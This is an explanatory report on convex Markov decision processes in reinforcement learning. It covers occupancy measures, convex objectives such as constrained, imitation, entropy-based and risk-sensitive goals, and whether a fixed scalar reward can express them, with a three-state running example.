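# Convex Markov decision processes and whether scalar reward is enough for them

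## What is a convex Markov decision process?

A convex Markov decision process is a model of sequential decision-making in which an agent tries to minimise a convex function of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. It extends the standard reinforcement learning problem, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Total reward is a linear function of visit frequencies, so spending twice as much time in a rewarding state brings twice the reward. A convex objective can also be nonlinear. For example, it can favour an agent that spreads its time evenly across states by making each further visit to a state count for less than the one before.

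Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) use the name "convex Markov decision process" in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, maximise the negative of the convex function, which is concave, and call the problem concave utility reinforcement learning. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, treat the convex problem as one case of a wider class, "general utility", which allows any function of the visit frequencies. The idea is older than these names. According to Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, objectives other than summed reward already appear in the early literature on stochastic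 control and operations research.

### States, actions and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A starting distribution p₀ gives the probability that the agent begins in each state. The state and action sets are finite throughout this report.

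The standard problem adds a scalar Markov reward r(s, a), which assigns each state-action pair a single number that does not depend on the time or the earlier history.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy gives each action a probability that depends only on the current state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state. A history-dependent policy may use everything the agent has seen and done so far. An agent maximizing summed reward in a finite MDP doesn't need this history, because some stationary, deterministic policy is always optimal (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*).

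When the interaction never ends, the sum of rewards can grow without limit. One usual remedy is to multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The other is to use the average reward per step over the long run.

The running example is an environment with three states. The agent starts in state s0 and makes a single choice. It goes to s1 with probability p or to s2 with probability 1−p, and stays there forever. The discount factor is 0.9. Santos and colleagues use the same layout in one of their proofs.

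### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure d of a policy records the expected share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair. In the discounted case,

d(s, a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), with t running from 0 upwards.

The weights (1−γ)γᵗ add up to 1, so the entries of d do too. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, offer a helpful picture. Imagine a clock that may stop the process at any step, with probability 1−γ each time. Then d(s, a) is the chance of finding the agent in state s, taking action a, at the moment the clock stops. With γ = 0.9 the agent completes nine moves on average before that happens. (Some authors, Zhang and colleagues among them, leave out the factor 1−γ, and their occupancies then add up to 1/(1−γ), which here would be 10.)

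In the running example only the states matter, so three numbers are enough. The agent is in s0 at step 0 and never again, which gives that state a share of 0.1. The remaining 0.9 goes to s1 or s2 according to the choice:

d = (0.1, 0.9p, 0.9(1−p)).

The average occupancy replaces the discounted fraction of time with the plain fraction over the first H steps, in the limit as H goes to infinity. In the example it would be (0, p, 1−p), because the single step in s0 becomes a negligible share of the total. The limit may not exist for a policy that changes over time. If an agent spends ten steps in one place, a hundred in another, a thousand back in the first, and so on, its running average never converges. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) handles such policies by admitting every limit of a subsequence of the running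 averages.

With the occupancy measure in hand, expected reward takes a very simple form. Write r·d for the inner product, that is, for r(s, a)d(s, a) summed over all pairs. Then

(1−γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s, a)

= Σₛ,ₐ r(s, a) · [(1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)] = r·d.

The first line writes out the expected reward at each step, and the second swaps the order of the two sums. The factor 1−γ scales every policy's score equally, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The same argument works for average reward, with 1/H in place of the discount weights. So standard reinforcement learning maximises a linear function of d whose coefficients are the rewards.

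### The set of achievable occupancies

Not every list of shares that adds up to 1 is achievable. In the running example no policy can spend more than a tenth of its discounted time in s0. What the environment allows comes down to one equation per state, together with the requirement that no share is negative:

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1−γ) p₀(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′).

The left side is the total share of time spent in s. The right side adds the share from starting in s to the share from arriving there from any state-action pair, including those in s itself. Summing the equations over all states gives D = (1−γ) + γD for the total D, so D = 1 and we don't need to impose that separately. For average occupancies, the starting term disappears, γ becomes 1, and we have to add back the condition that the shares sum to 1.

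For s1 in the example the equation reads d(s1) = 0.9 × (0.1p + d(s1)), which gives d(s1) = 0.9p, as before.

These are linear equations and inequalities, and they define a polytope K, the higher-dimensional analogue of a polygon. Like any polytope, K is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Suppose one policy has occupancy d₁ and another has occupancy d₂. If an agent tosses a fair coin at the start of each episode to choose one of them, and follows it to the end, its expected occupancy is ½d₁ + ½d₂, the midpoint of the line between d₁ and d₂. An agent that picks a policy at random from a list and keeps it for the whole episode is following a mixture policy.

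Every point of K also belongs to some stationary policy, and recovering it takes one division:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σₐ′ d(s, a′).

In a state that the agent never visits, the denominator is zero, and the policy can choose any action there. Averaging two policies' occupancies can give a different policy from averaging their action probabilities. Suppose the first policy spends 0.4 of its time in a state and always goes left there, while the second spends 0.2 of its time there and always goes right. The even mixture of their occupancies has shares of 0.2 for left and 0.1 for right, so the stationary policy with that occupancy goes left with probability two thirds, whereas averaging the action probabilities would give one half.

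Letting policies use memory does not enlarge the set of achievable occupancy measures. For any policy, there is a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure, a result that appears in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018). Luo and Pappas prove the counterpart for average occupancies, assuming the MDP is unichain, meaning that no stationary policy can leave the agent trapped in one of several separate regions depending on chance.

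Without that assumption, stationary policies may not be enough. Suppose an agent is in a room it can leave but never re-enter. If its stationary policy has any positive probability of leaving at each step, the agent spends all its time outside in the long run. If that probability is zero, it spends all its time inside. An even split in expectation requires a policy that changes over time, such as one that tosses a coin at the first step to decide whether to leave or stay for good. For this reason, Santos and colleagues search over stationary policies in the discounted and unichain cases, but allow time-varying ones when an average-reward MDP can trap the agent in different regions.

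The corners of K come from deterministic policies. Luo and Pappas prove this for the average-reward case, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the discounted version. If a deterministic policy's occupancy were a blend of two others, both of those would give zero weight to every action the policy never takes. Their policies would then take the same actions as the deterministic policy in every state they visit, so all three occupancies would be equal. If a policy randomises in a state it visits, its occupancy lies between those of policies that don't, so it cannot be a corner. K can have a great many corners. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A| to the power |S| deterministic policies (*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, 2024), so ten states with four actions each already give more than a million.

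A linear function on a polytope always reaches its best value at one or more corners. If several corners tie, every point between them is also optimal. This is the geometric version of the fact that some deterministic policy always maximizes summed reward.

In the running example, K is the line segment from (0.1, 0.9, 0), where the agent always goes to s1, to (0.1, 0, 0.9), where it always goes to s2.

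### Convex objectives

A function f is convex if, for any two points d₁ and d₂ and any α between 0 and 1,

f(αd₁ + (1−α)d₂) ≤ αf(d₁) + (1−α)f(d₂).

The graph of a convex function f can be pictured as a bowl. A string stretched between any two points on the inside wall never passes below the surface. If f is linear, the graph is a plane and the string lies on it. If every such string runs above the surface everywhere between its ends, f is strictly convex.

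A convex MDP is then the problem

minimise f(d) over all d in K,

where f is convex. Choosing f(d) = −r·d gives back the standard problem with reward r. Authors who prefer to maximise work with the concave function F = −f, and nothing of substance changes. Lin and colleagues study episodes of fixed length, with a separate occupancy for each step and an objective that adds up one concave function per step.

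Because f and K are both convex, any local minimum of f over K is also a global minimum, though it need not be at a corner of K.

The running example uses the sum of squares, f(d) = ‖d‖² = d(s0)² + d(s1)² + d(s2)². When shares must add up to 1, their squares add up to least when the shares are equal, so minimising f rewards even visiting. Substituting the occupancy from above gives

f = 0.01 + 0.81 (p² + (1−p)²).

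| p | Occupancy of (s0, s1, s2) | f(d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.1, 0, 0.9) | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | (0.1, 0.225, 0.675) | 0.516 |
| 0.5 | (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) | 0.415 |
| 0.75 | (0.1, 0.675, 0.225) | 0.516 |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.9, 0) | 0.82 |

The minimum is at p = 1/2, the middle of the segment, and the two deterministic policies at the ends are the worst available. Visiting every state equally would score 1/3, but this is impossible because the environment fixes the share of s0 at 0.1. No fixed reward makes p = 1/2 the only optimal choice. The figures change if only a few episodes count.

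One more tool from convex analysis comes up constantly in this subject. The Fenchel conjugate of f is another function, f∗, which takes a vector λ with one entry for each entry of d:

f∗(λ) = the largest value of λ·d − f(d) over all d.

We can picture λ as the slope of a straight line that starts below the bowl and rises until it just touches. The line then crosses the vertical axis at height −f∗(λ). For the one-dimensional bowl x² and slope 1, the line x − 1/4 touches the bowl at x = 1/2, so the conjugate is 1/4. For f(d) = ‖d‖², the same calculation gives contact at d = λ/2 and f∗(λ) = ‖λ‖²/4.

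The conjugate is useful because the construction also runs backwards. Draw the touching line for every possible slope, and at each point keep the highest of them. The result is the bowl again:

f(d) = the largest value of λ·d − f∗(λ) over all λ.

Zahavy and colleagues recall that the recovery succeeds if and only if f is convex and lower semi-continuous, a mild requirement that excludes certain jumps. For the sum of squares, the best slope at d is λ = 2d, which gives 2‖d‖² − ‖d‖² = ‖d‖², which equals f(d). So a convex function is a maximum of linear ones. When λ is fixed, the problem is to minimise λ·d minus a constant, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −λ.

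### Why Bellman's equation fails

Most classical methods for MDPs rest on an equation due to the mathematician Richard Bellman. Let V∗(s) be the greatest expected discounted reward obtainable from state s onwards. Then

V∗(s) = the largest value, over actions a, of r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′).

The best total from the current state is the reward for the next action plus the discounted best total from wherever that action leads. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to a rough guess at V∗ brings the guess closer to V∗, since each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Belomestny and colleagues derive value iteration from this. Q-learning is a related method that estimates the value of each action from sampled experience.

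The Bellman equation separates the present step from everything after it and scores each possible next state on its own before averaging. Both steps are valid when the objective is linear, but in general neither is valid for a convex objective.

Take the split in time first. Any discounted occupancy is a blend d = (1−γ)e + γd′, where e describes the first step and d′ the occupancy from the second step on. For the sum of squares,

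‖d‖² = (1−γ)²‖e‖² + 2γ(1−γ) e·d′ + γ²‖d′‖².

The middle term measures how much later visits overlap with the first one. Because of this term, the best way to continue depends on where the agent has already been, not only on its current state.

The running example has no such overlap, because the agent never returns to s0, but the second split still fails. An agent certain to end up in s1 scores 0.82, and so does an agent certain to end up in s2. Scoring the two branches separately and then averaging would therefore give 0.82 for every p, but the true score at p = 1/2 is 0.415. The effect of sending the agent to s1 more often depends on how often the policy already sends it there. That is a property of the whole policy, so a number attached to s1 can't represent it.

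Zhang and colleagues conclude that, without additivity, the value function is not even well defined for general utilities, so temporal-difference learning and Q-learning, which estimate it, do not apply. Lin and colleagues also conclude that standard value-based methods do not apply, and instead optimise the policy directly. Milosevic and Scherf see a smaller problem. They consider Q-learning the only major family of methods that does not work without modification, because methods that improve a policy in small steps already rely on a local linear approximation, and a smooth convex function has one at every point.

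If the transition probabilities are known and the state space is small, a general-purpose convex solver can search K directly. A learning agent, however, doesn't know K, sees its own occupancy only through noisy samples, and adjusts the parameters of a policy instead of choosing d itself. Usually, d is a nonlinear function of those parameters. For example, if the same probability p governs two choices in a row, the chance of reaching the state after them is p². A problem can therefore be convex in d but not in the policy parameters. Belomestny and colleagues use the term "hidden convexity" for problems that become convex after such a change of variables, and note that under suitable conditions gradient methods working on the policy can still reach the global optimum.

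## Which goals take this form, and which do not?

A few rules are enough to classify most goals. Linear functions of d are convex, and so is a convex function of a linear function of d. The sum of two convex functions is convex, and so is their pointwise maximum. Their pointwise minimum usually isn't, which is why several goals that seem to take this form do not.

### Limits and worst cases

The oldest examples add a limit to an ordinary reward problem. A delivery robot might have to make as many deliveries as it can while spending no more than 5% of its time in a busy corridor. With a reward r, a cost c and a limit C, the problem is

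maximise r·d over all d in K, subject to c·d ≤ C.

This is a constrained MDP. The limit is linear in d, so the points of K that satisfy it form a smaller polytope. The problem becomes a convex MDP if f(d) is −r·d where the limit holds and infinity elsewhere.

Suppose that s1 in the running example gives a reward of 1 per step, and that the agent may spend at most 0.6 of its discounted time there. The best choice is p = 2/3, because 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. Always going to s1 exceeds the limit, and always going to s2 gets no reward. The limit cuts the polytope and creates a new corner, which corresponds to a randomised policy.

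Zhang and colleagues trace such constraints back to a 1965 paper by Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein. Lodewijk Kallenberg wrote about MDPs as linear programs over occupancies in 1983 and about "non-standard" utilities, an older name for general utilities, in 1994. Eitan Altman published a book on the constraints in 1999.

A softer version replaces the limit with a penalty that grows without bound as the agent approaches it:

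f(d) = −r·d − β log(C − c·d), with β > 0.

The negative logarithm is convex and C − c·d is linear, so f is convex. With β = 0.05, the agent in the example spends 0.55 of its time in s1 instead of 0.6 (p is about 0.61), and this fraction approaches 0.6 as β shrinks. The limits can also be convex instead of linear, as Zahavy and colleagues show. For example, an agent might have to keep its occupancy within some distance of a trusted policy's.

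Some constrained problems do not take this form. Belomestny and colleagues allow each constraint to have its own discount factor. A constraint with a different discount factor is linear in a different occupancy measure, so the problem involves more than a single d.

Another way to combine several rewards is to maximise the one that comes out worst:

f(d) = the largest value of −rᵢ·d over i = 1, …, n.

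This is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions. Suppose one person benefits from time spent in s1 and another from time spent in s2. The agent then maximises the smaller of 0.9p and 0.9(1−p) by choosing p = 1/2, which gives each person 0.45. This is fair only on average, because in any one episode one person gets 0.9 and the other gets nothing.

The list of rewards can also be infinite. Suppose a vector of features φ(s, a) describes each state-action pair, such as a robot's position and speed. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring by maximising the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix

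M(d) = Σₛ,ₐ d(s, a) φ(s, a) φ(s, a)ᵀ.

That eigenvalue is the smallest value of Σₛ,ₐ d(s, a) (v·φ(s, a))² over all unit vectors v. For each v, the sum is an ordinary expected reward of (v·φ(s, a))² per step. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore a worst case over infinitely many rewards, and it is concave in d. Maximising it pushes the agent to vary its features in every direction, but the agent doesn't have to visit every state. If s1 has features (1, 0), s2 has (0, 1) and s0 has (0, 0), the eigenvalues are 0.9p and 0.9(1−p), and the maximum is again at p = 1/2.

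### Matching an expert

In apprenticeship learning the agent has no reward, only demonstrations by an expert, from which it estimates the expert's occupancy d_E. Zahavy and colleagues credit Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng (2004) with posing the task as

minimise f(d) = ‖d − d_E‖.

Any norm is convex, by the triangle inequality. If the expert in the running example goes to s1 three times out of four, the squared Euclidean distance is 1.62(p − 0.75)², and the agent's best choice is to do the same.

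In a large environment the agent can compare average features instead of whole occupancies, which leaves far fewer numbers to match. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, show that the Euclidean distance between the two feature averages is also a worst case, equal to the agent's largest excess cost over the expert among all costs of the form w·φ with ‖w‖ ≤ 1. However, poorly chosen features can hide differences that matter. If the only feature in the running example records whether the agent has left s0, every value of p matches the expert perfectly.

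A common alternative to a norm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(d‖d_E) = Σₛ,ₐ d(s, a) log(d(s, a) / d_E(s, a)).

The divergence Σ d log(d/d_E) is convex in d because x log x is convex and the remaining term, −Σ d log d_E, is linear. It is infinite if the agent spends any time where the expert spends none, but stays finite if the agent never visits some places the expert does. Swapping the two arguments reverses this.

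Zhang and colleagues use the KL divergence to keep an agent close to a demonstrator's state distribution. Equation 2.9 of their paper is missing a minus sign. It sets the utility F equal to the divergence, which is convex, and because they maximise their utilities, this would drive the agent away from the demonstrator. Their text correctly describes minimising the divergence.

Exact matching is a poor goal when demonstrations are few. Ho and Ermon point out that most state-action pairs in a large environment will never appear in the data, so an exact match would force the agent to avoid them for no good reason. Their method, known as GAIL, uses a smoother measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

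JS(d, d_E) = ½KL(d‖m) + ½KL(d_E‖m), where m = ½(d + d_E).

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares both occupancies with their midpoint, so it never exceeds log 2. In practice, a classifier learns to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the expert's, and the agent learns to produce pairs that the classifier labels as the expert's. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives the full objective as JS(d, d_E) − λH, where H measures how random the agent's actions are and λ sets its weight.

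GAIL belongs to a larger family. Ho and Ermon start from inverse reinforcement learning, the search for a cost function that explains the expert's behaviour, and add a convex penalty ψ on the cost function. They prove that learning a cost this way and then optimising a policy for it is equivalent to minimising ψ∗(d − d_E) − H, where ψ∗ is the Fenchel conjugate of ψ. A conjugate is always convex, so every choice of ψ gives a convex measure of mismatch.

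### Even visits and random actions

An agent with neither a reward nor an expert can still try to see as much of its environment as possible. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, propose maximising the entropy of the state distribution,

H(d) = −Σₛ d(s) log d(s), where d(s) = Σₐ d(s, a).

Negative entropy is a sum of x log x terms, so it is convex. In the running example, the entropy (with natural logarithms) is 0.949 at p = 1/2 and 0.325 at either end. An even spread would have an entropy of log 3, or 1.099, but it cannot be achieved in this example.

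Maximising entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, because that divergence equals log|S| − H(d). Hazan and colleagues also consider other target distributions Q, and a cross-entropy objective that minimises the average of −log d(s) over states drawn from Q. They note that with a uniform Q, this objective may encourage even coverage more strongly than entropy does. In the running example, the agent never visits s1 at p = 0, so the cross-entropy is infinite, whereas the entropy has only dropped to 0.325.

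Several common algorithms also maximise "entropy", but they mean the randomness of the agent's actions. Soft actor-critic, for example, adds a bonus for choosing actions unpredictably. The expected bonus per step is

H(A|S) = −Σₛ,ₐ d(s, a) log π(a|s).

A policy can have high action entropy and still visit states unevenly. Suppose s0 in the running example has three actions, two leading to s1 and one to s2. Action entropy is greatest when the agent picks each action with probability 1/3, so it reaches s1 with probability 2/3. State entropy is still greatest at p = 1/2.

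Action entropy is nevertheless concave in d, so its negative also fits the convex form. Substituting π(a|s) = d(s, a)/d(s) gives

−H(A|S) = Σₛ,ₐ d(s, a) log(d(s, a) / d(s)).

In *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) prove that −H(A|S) is convex in d and remark that this isn't immediately obvious. H(A|S) is the joint entropy of states and actions minus the entropy of states, and a difference of two concave functions need not be concave. Convexity follows because x log(x/y) is jointly convex in x and y, and d(s, a) and d(s) are both linear in d.

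The two policies from the previous section, one that always goes left in a certain state and one that always goes right, illustrate this. Both have zero action entropy in that state. Their even mixture goes left there with probability two thirds and contributes 0.19 to the entropy, so averaging the occupancies raises the entropy above the average of the two policies' entropies.

Action entropy also has a version of Bellman's equation, which most convex objectives lack, because its bonus, −log π(a|s), depends only on what the policy does in the current state. Neu and colleagues derive a version in which the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum over actions. The corresponding bonus for state entropy would involve −log d(s), which depends on the whole policy.

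*A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (2023) shows that adding any non-negative mixture of the two entropies to a reward still gives a convex problem. Their relative weights determine whether the agent explores mainly by varying its actions or the states it visits.

### Learning different skills

In *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues reverse the aim of matching. Their method, DIAYN, trains a mixture policy in which each policy on the list is a "skill", z. A classifier predicts the skill from the states the agent visits, and the agent earns more reward when the classifier succeeds. Without task reward, simulated robots learned to run, hop and do backflips.

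Apart from a bonus for action entropy, DIAYN maximises the mutual information between skills and states. Zahavy and colleagues rewrite this as

I(S; Z) = Σ_z p(z) KL(d_z‖d̄), where d̄ = Σ_k p(k) d_k.

Here p(z) is the probability of skill z, d_z is the state distribution under its policy, and d̄ is the average of d_z over skills. The KL divergence is jointly convex in its two arguments, so the sum is convex in the skills' occupancies. Minimising the sum would be a convex MDP whose solution makes all the skills alike. DIAYN's problem is not a convex MDP because DIAYN maximises the sum.

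In the running example, if one of two equally likely skills always goes to s1 and the other always goes to s2, the mutual information is 0.9 log 2, or about 0.62. Swapping the skills gives the same value. Halfway between these two solutions, both skills have p = 1/2 and the mutual information is zero. A concave function would be at least 0.62 there, so this objective is not concave.

GAIL uses the same formula with the opposite sign. If one "skill" is the agent, the other is the fixed expert, and each has probability ½, the sum equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimises.

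Zahavy and colleagues correct this part of their paper in a footnote. Changing one skill's occupancy also changes the average d̄, and therefore every other skill's distance from it. An earlier version left this effect out of the gradient, so its reward had an extra "gradient correction" term. Including the effect cancels that term and leaves DIAYN's usual reward, log p(z|s) − log p(z).

If the policies are fixed and only the probabilities p(z) can vary, however, maximizing mutual information is a convex problem, because mutual information is concave in those probabilities. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats these methods as choosing a distribution over all possible policies. The best distribution gives almost every policy probability zero, and the few policies it does use don't, in general, include an optimal one for every possible reward. Under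 some assumptions, their average state distribution is the best starting point for learning to maximize a reward that an adversary chooses.

### Risk

An investor may care about a strategy's worst outcomes as well as its average return. Two standard measures of this risk are the variance of the return and the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. Both depend on how returns differ between episodes, which the expected occupancy does not include.

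To see what it misses, take a single state with two actions, one paying 1 and the other paying 0. One agent tosses a coin at the start and repeats the chosen action forever. Another tosses a coin at every step. Both spend half their time on each action in expectation, so they have the same d. With a discount factor of 0.9 and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the results are very different:

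| | One toss per episode | One toss per step |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the return | 0.25 | 0.013 |
| CVaR, worst half of episodes | 0 | about 0.4 |

No function of d, convex or not, can distinguish these agents. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) nevertheless list risk-averse learning, along with skill discovery, as an application of convex reinforcement learning in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*. They use "convex" loosely, explaining in a footnote that they mean it as a contrast with linear objectives and that their objective functions may be non-convex.

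One way to bring risk back within reach of d is to measure it per step. Pick a state-action pair at random according to d, and ask how much its reward varies. The variance is then

r²·d − (r·d)²,

where r² squares each reward separately. This is a function of d, but a concave one, because it subtracts a convex square from a linear term. Minimising it is not a convex problem. Jerzy Filar, Kallenberg and Huey-Miin Lee studied penalties on the variability of rewards in 1989, using nonlinear programs over occupancies.

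Per-step CVaR has the same difficulty. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, write it as

the largest value, over thresholds t, of Σₛ,ₐ d(s, a) [t − max(t − r(s, a), 0)/α].

For each t the sum is linear in d, so the largest value over t is convex in d, and a risk-averse agent wants to maximise it. Lee and colleagues use the linearity: once t is fixed, the expression in square brackets is an ordinary reward that a standard algorithm can maximise, so they only have to search over t. The drawback is that per-step risk differs from the risk of the return. For example, the two coin-tossing agents have the same per-step variance, 0.25, and the same per-step CVaR for the worst half, 0.

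### Value for the first visit

A drone surveying wildlife learns a lot from its first pass over an area and little from its second, so its objective needs diminishing returns within each flight. State entropy also gives diminishing returns, but to the average time spent in a state over all episodes.

Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, model such goals with a function F of the set of states that the agent actually visits. F is submodular if adding a state v to a smaller set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger one:

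F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B), whenever A is contained in B and v is not in B.

The objective is the expected value of F over episodes. It also lies outside the convex form, as the coin-tossing agents show. Suppose each action is worth 1 the first time the agent takes it in an episode and 0 after that. Over ten steps, the agent that tosses once always gets 1, while the agent that tosses at every step gets almost 2 on average, even though their occupancies are the same.

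Adding the set of visited states to the current state would allow ordinary rewards to be used, but the number of states would then grow exponentially. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, under common assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best possible value, even when every action has a deterministic outcome. Their algorithm, SUBPO, improves the policy step by step and credits each move with the value it adds to what the agent has already covered.

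They tested SUBPO on a simulated drone survey of gorilla nests in the Kagwene Gorilla Sanctuary. A standard method that counted an area's full value on every visit stayed over one dense cluster of nests, while SUBPO spread its flights out. For a limited class of goals, they also prove that SUBPO reaches at least a fraction 1 − c of the best value, where c measures how much a state's value can fall once the agent has visited other states. If repeat visits add no value, c is 1, so the guaranteed fraction is zero.

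For other goals, by contrast, visiting two states together is worth more than the sum of their separate values. For example, an agent that designs molecules one atom at a time may need a particular combination of atoms. De Santi, Prajapat and Krause (2024), in *Global Reinforcement Learning*, handle both cases by replacing the objective with a sequence of additive approximations, each of which is an ordinary reward problem. Their guarantees weaken as the goal becomes less additive, and their method assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities.

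A reward that can be any function of the whole trajectory is even more general. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating a goal according to the policy rankings each can express. They argue that none is both more expressive than all the others and easy to optimise with current techniques.

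## Can one fixed reward express a convex objective?

Because a convex function is a maximum of linear ones, there is a tempting shortcut. Minimising f over K is the same as solving

min over d in K of max over λ of [λ·d − f∗(λ)],

and Zahavy and colleagues use a minimax theorem to swap the min and the max without changing the value. Let λ∗ be the best λ in the swapped problem. With λ∗ fixed, what remains is an ordinary problem with reward −λ∗. If every solution of that problem also minimised f, a convex MDP would just be a standard problem whose reward takes some work to find.

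Lemma 1 of their paper rules this out. For some MDP and some convex f, no scalar Markov reward r satisfies

argmax r·d = argmin f(d), with d ranging over K on both sides.

Here argmax r·d is the set of all occupancies that maximise the reward, and argmin f(d) is the set of all that minimise f.

For any r, some deterministic policy is a maximiser, because a linear function on K reaches its maximum at a corner. But for some f, no deterministic policy is a minimiser. The set on the left then contains a deterministic policy's occupancy that the set on the right lacks, so the two sets differ. Zahavy and colleagues use negative entropy as f. The sum of squares in the running example is another such f, since its only minimiser is p = 1/2.

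The lemma shows only that a bad case exists, but the geometry of K gives an exact condition. The maximisers of a linear function on a polytope form a face, which may be a corner, an edge, a larger side or the whole polytope. Conversely, every face is the set of maximisers of some linear function. So a reward with exactly the right maximisers exists if and only if the minimisers of f form a face of K. In the running example K is a line segment, whose only faces are its two ends and the whole segment, so no reward has the midpoint as its only maximiser.

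### Three meanings of "express"

Equality of two sets is only one possible standard. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards…*, discuss both weaker and stronger ones. For a convex objective, three are worth separating:

- A reward *permits* the goal if some minimiser of f is among its maximisers.
- A reward *selects* the goal if its maximisers are exactly the minimisers of f, as in Lemma 1.
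- A reward *ranks* policies correctly if r·d₁ > r·d₂ whenever f(d₁) < f(d₂), and the other way round.

Correct ranking implies selection, and selection implies permission.

Skalse and Abate describe which sets of policies can be the full set of optimal policies for some reward. Each such set consists of all policies that use only allowed actions, given a fixed list of one or more allowed actions in each state. A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly these policies optimal. Conversely, for any reward, all optimal policies share the same action values, so the allowed actions in each state are those with the highest value. Here "optimal" means optimal from every state, because a policy that is optimal only from the start can do anything in states it never reaches. They conclude that no reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only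 optimal policy, because if that policy is optimal, so is always playing rock.

Even some goals that don't need randomness can't be captured by any reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give examples in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, where they consider only deterministic policies. In one, an agent has the same two actions in each of two states, and the acceptable policies are the two that use a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both of these optimal also makes the other two policies optimal.

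A convex objective can separate them. Suppose the agent spends half its time in each state whatever it does, and takes action 1 with probability x in one state and y in the other. The function

f = (x + y − 1)²

is convex in the occupancy, because x and y are twice the shares of the corresponding state-action pairs. It is 0 for the two acceptable policies and 1 for the other two. A reward's value, by contrast, has the form a + bx + cy. The acceptable policies score a + b and a + c, while the others score a and a + b + c, so both pairs have the same total. If the acceptable policies share the highest score, all four must tie. Geometrically, K is a square here, and the minimisers of f form its diagonal, which isn't a face.

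Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that turns the requirements into linear inequalities on the rewards, then either finds a suitable reward or establishes that there is none. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Under nearly all conditions, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the policies within a set became less alike. We can infer little from random sets about how often the goals people care about would have no suitable reward, but the failures aren't limited to a few contrived cases.

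Skalse and Abate prefer ranking as the standard. In a complex environment, training rarely finds the exact optimum, so the reward also has to compare imperfect policies correctly. No fixed reward can do this in the running example. The sum of squares ranks p = 0 and p = 1 equally and puts p = 1/2 above both, but a reward's value is linear in p, so if it is equal at p = 0 and p = 1, it is the same for every p.

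Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, which requires every acceptable policy to score higher than every unacceptable one but lets acceptable policies differ in score. Suppose the acceptable policies are those with f of at most 0.516, which means p from 0.25 to 0.75. If a reward scores p = 0.25 higher than p = 0, its value rises with p, so it also scores p = 1, which is unacceptable, higher than p = 0.75. No fixed reward can therefore meet the looser standard either.

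A reward can rank policies as a function f does even when f is nonlinear. For example, exp(−r·d) is convex and ranks policies exactly as r does. Any strictly decreasing function of r·d gives the same ranking, because only the order matters.

Skalse and Abate prove a related theorem about objectives that combine several rewards. If some single reward reproduces the combined ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Maximising the lowest of several rewards therefore has no equivalent single reward, unless one of them is never higher than any of the others. In the earlier example, one person benefits from s1 and the other from s2. Neither is always worse off, so no single reward gives the right ranking.

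They suggest, as an intuition, that the best policy for such a goal may have to remember how much of each reward it has already collected. That explanation doesn't fit their objective, defined as the smallest of several expected returns. Expected returns depend only on d, so memory adds nothing in the discounted case. The goal may require a randomised policy instead.

### The tie at the optimum

A fixed reward that makes the right policy optimal is easy to find, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. The gradient of the objective f gives a more informative reward.

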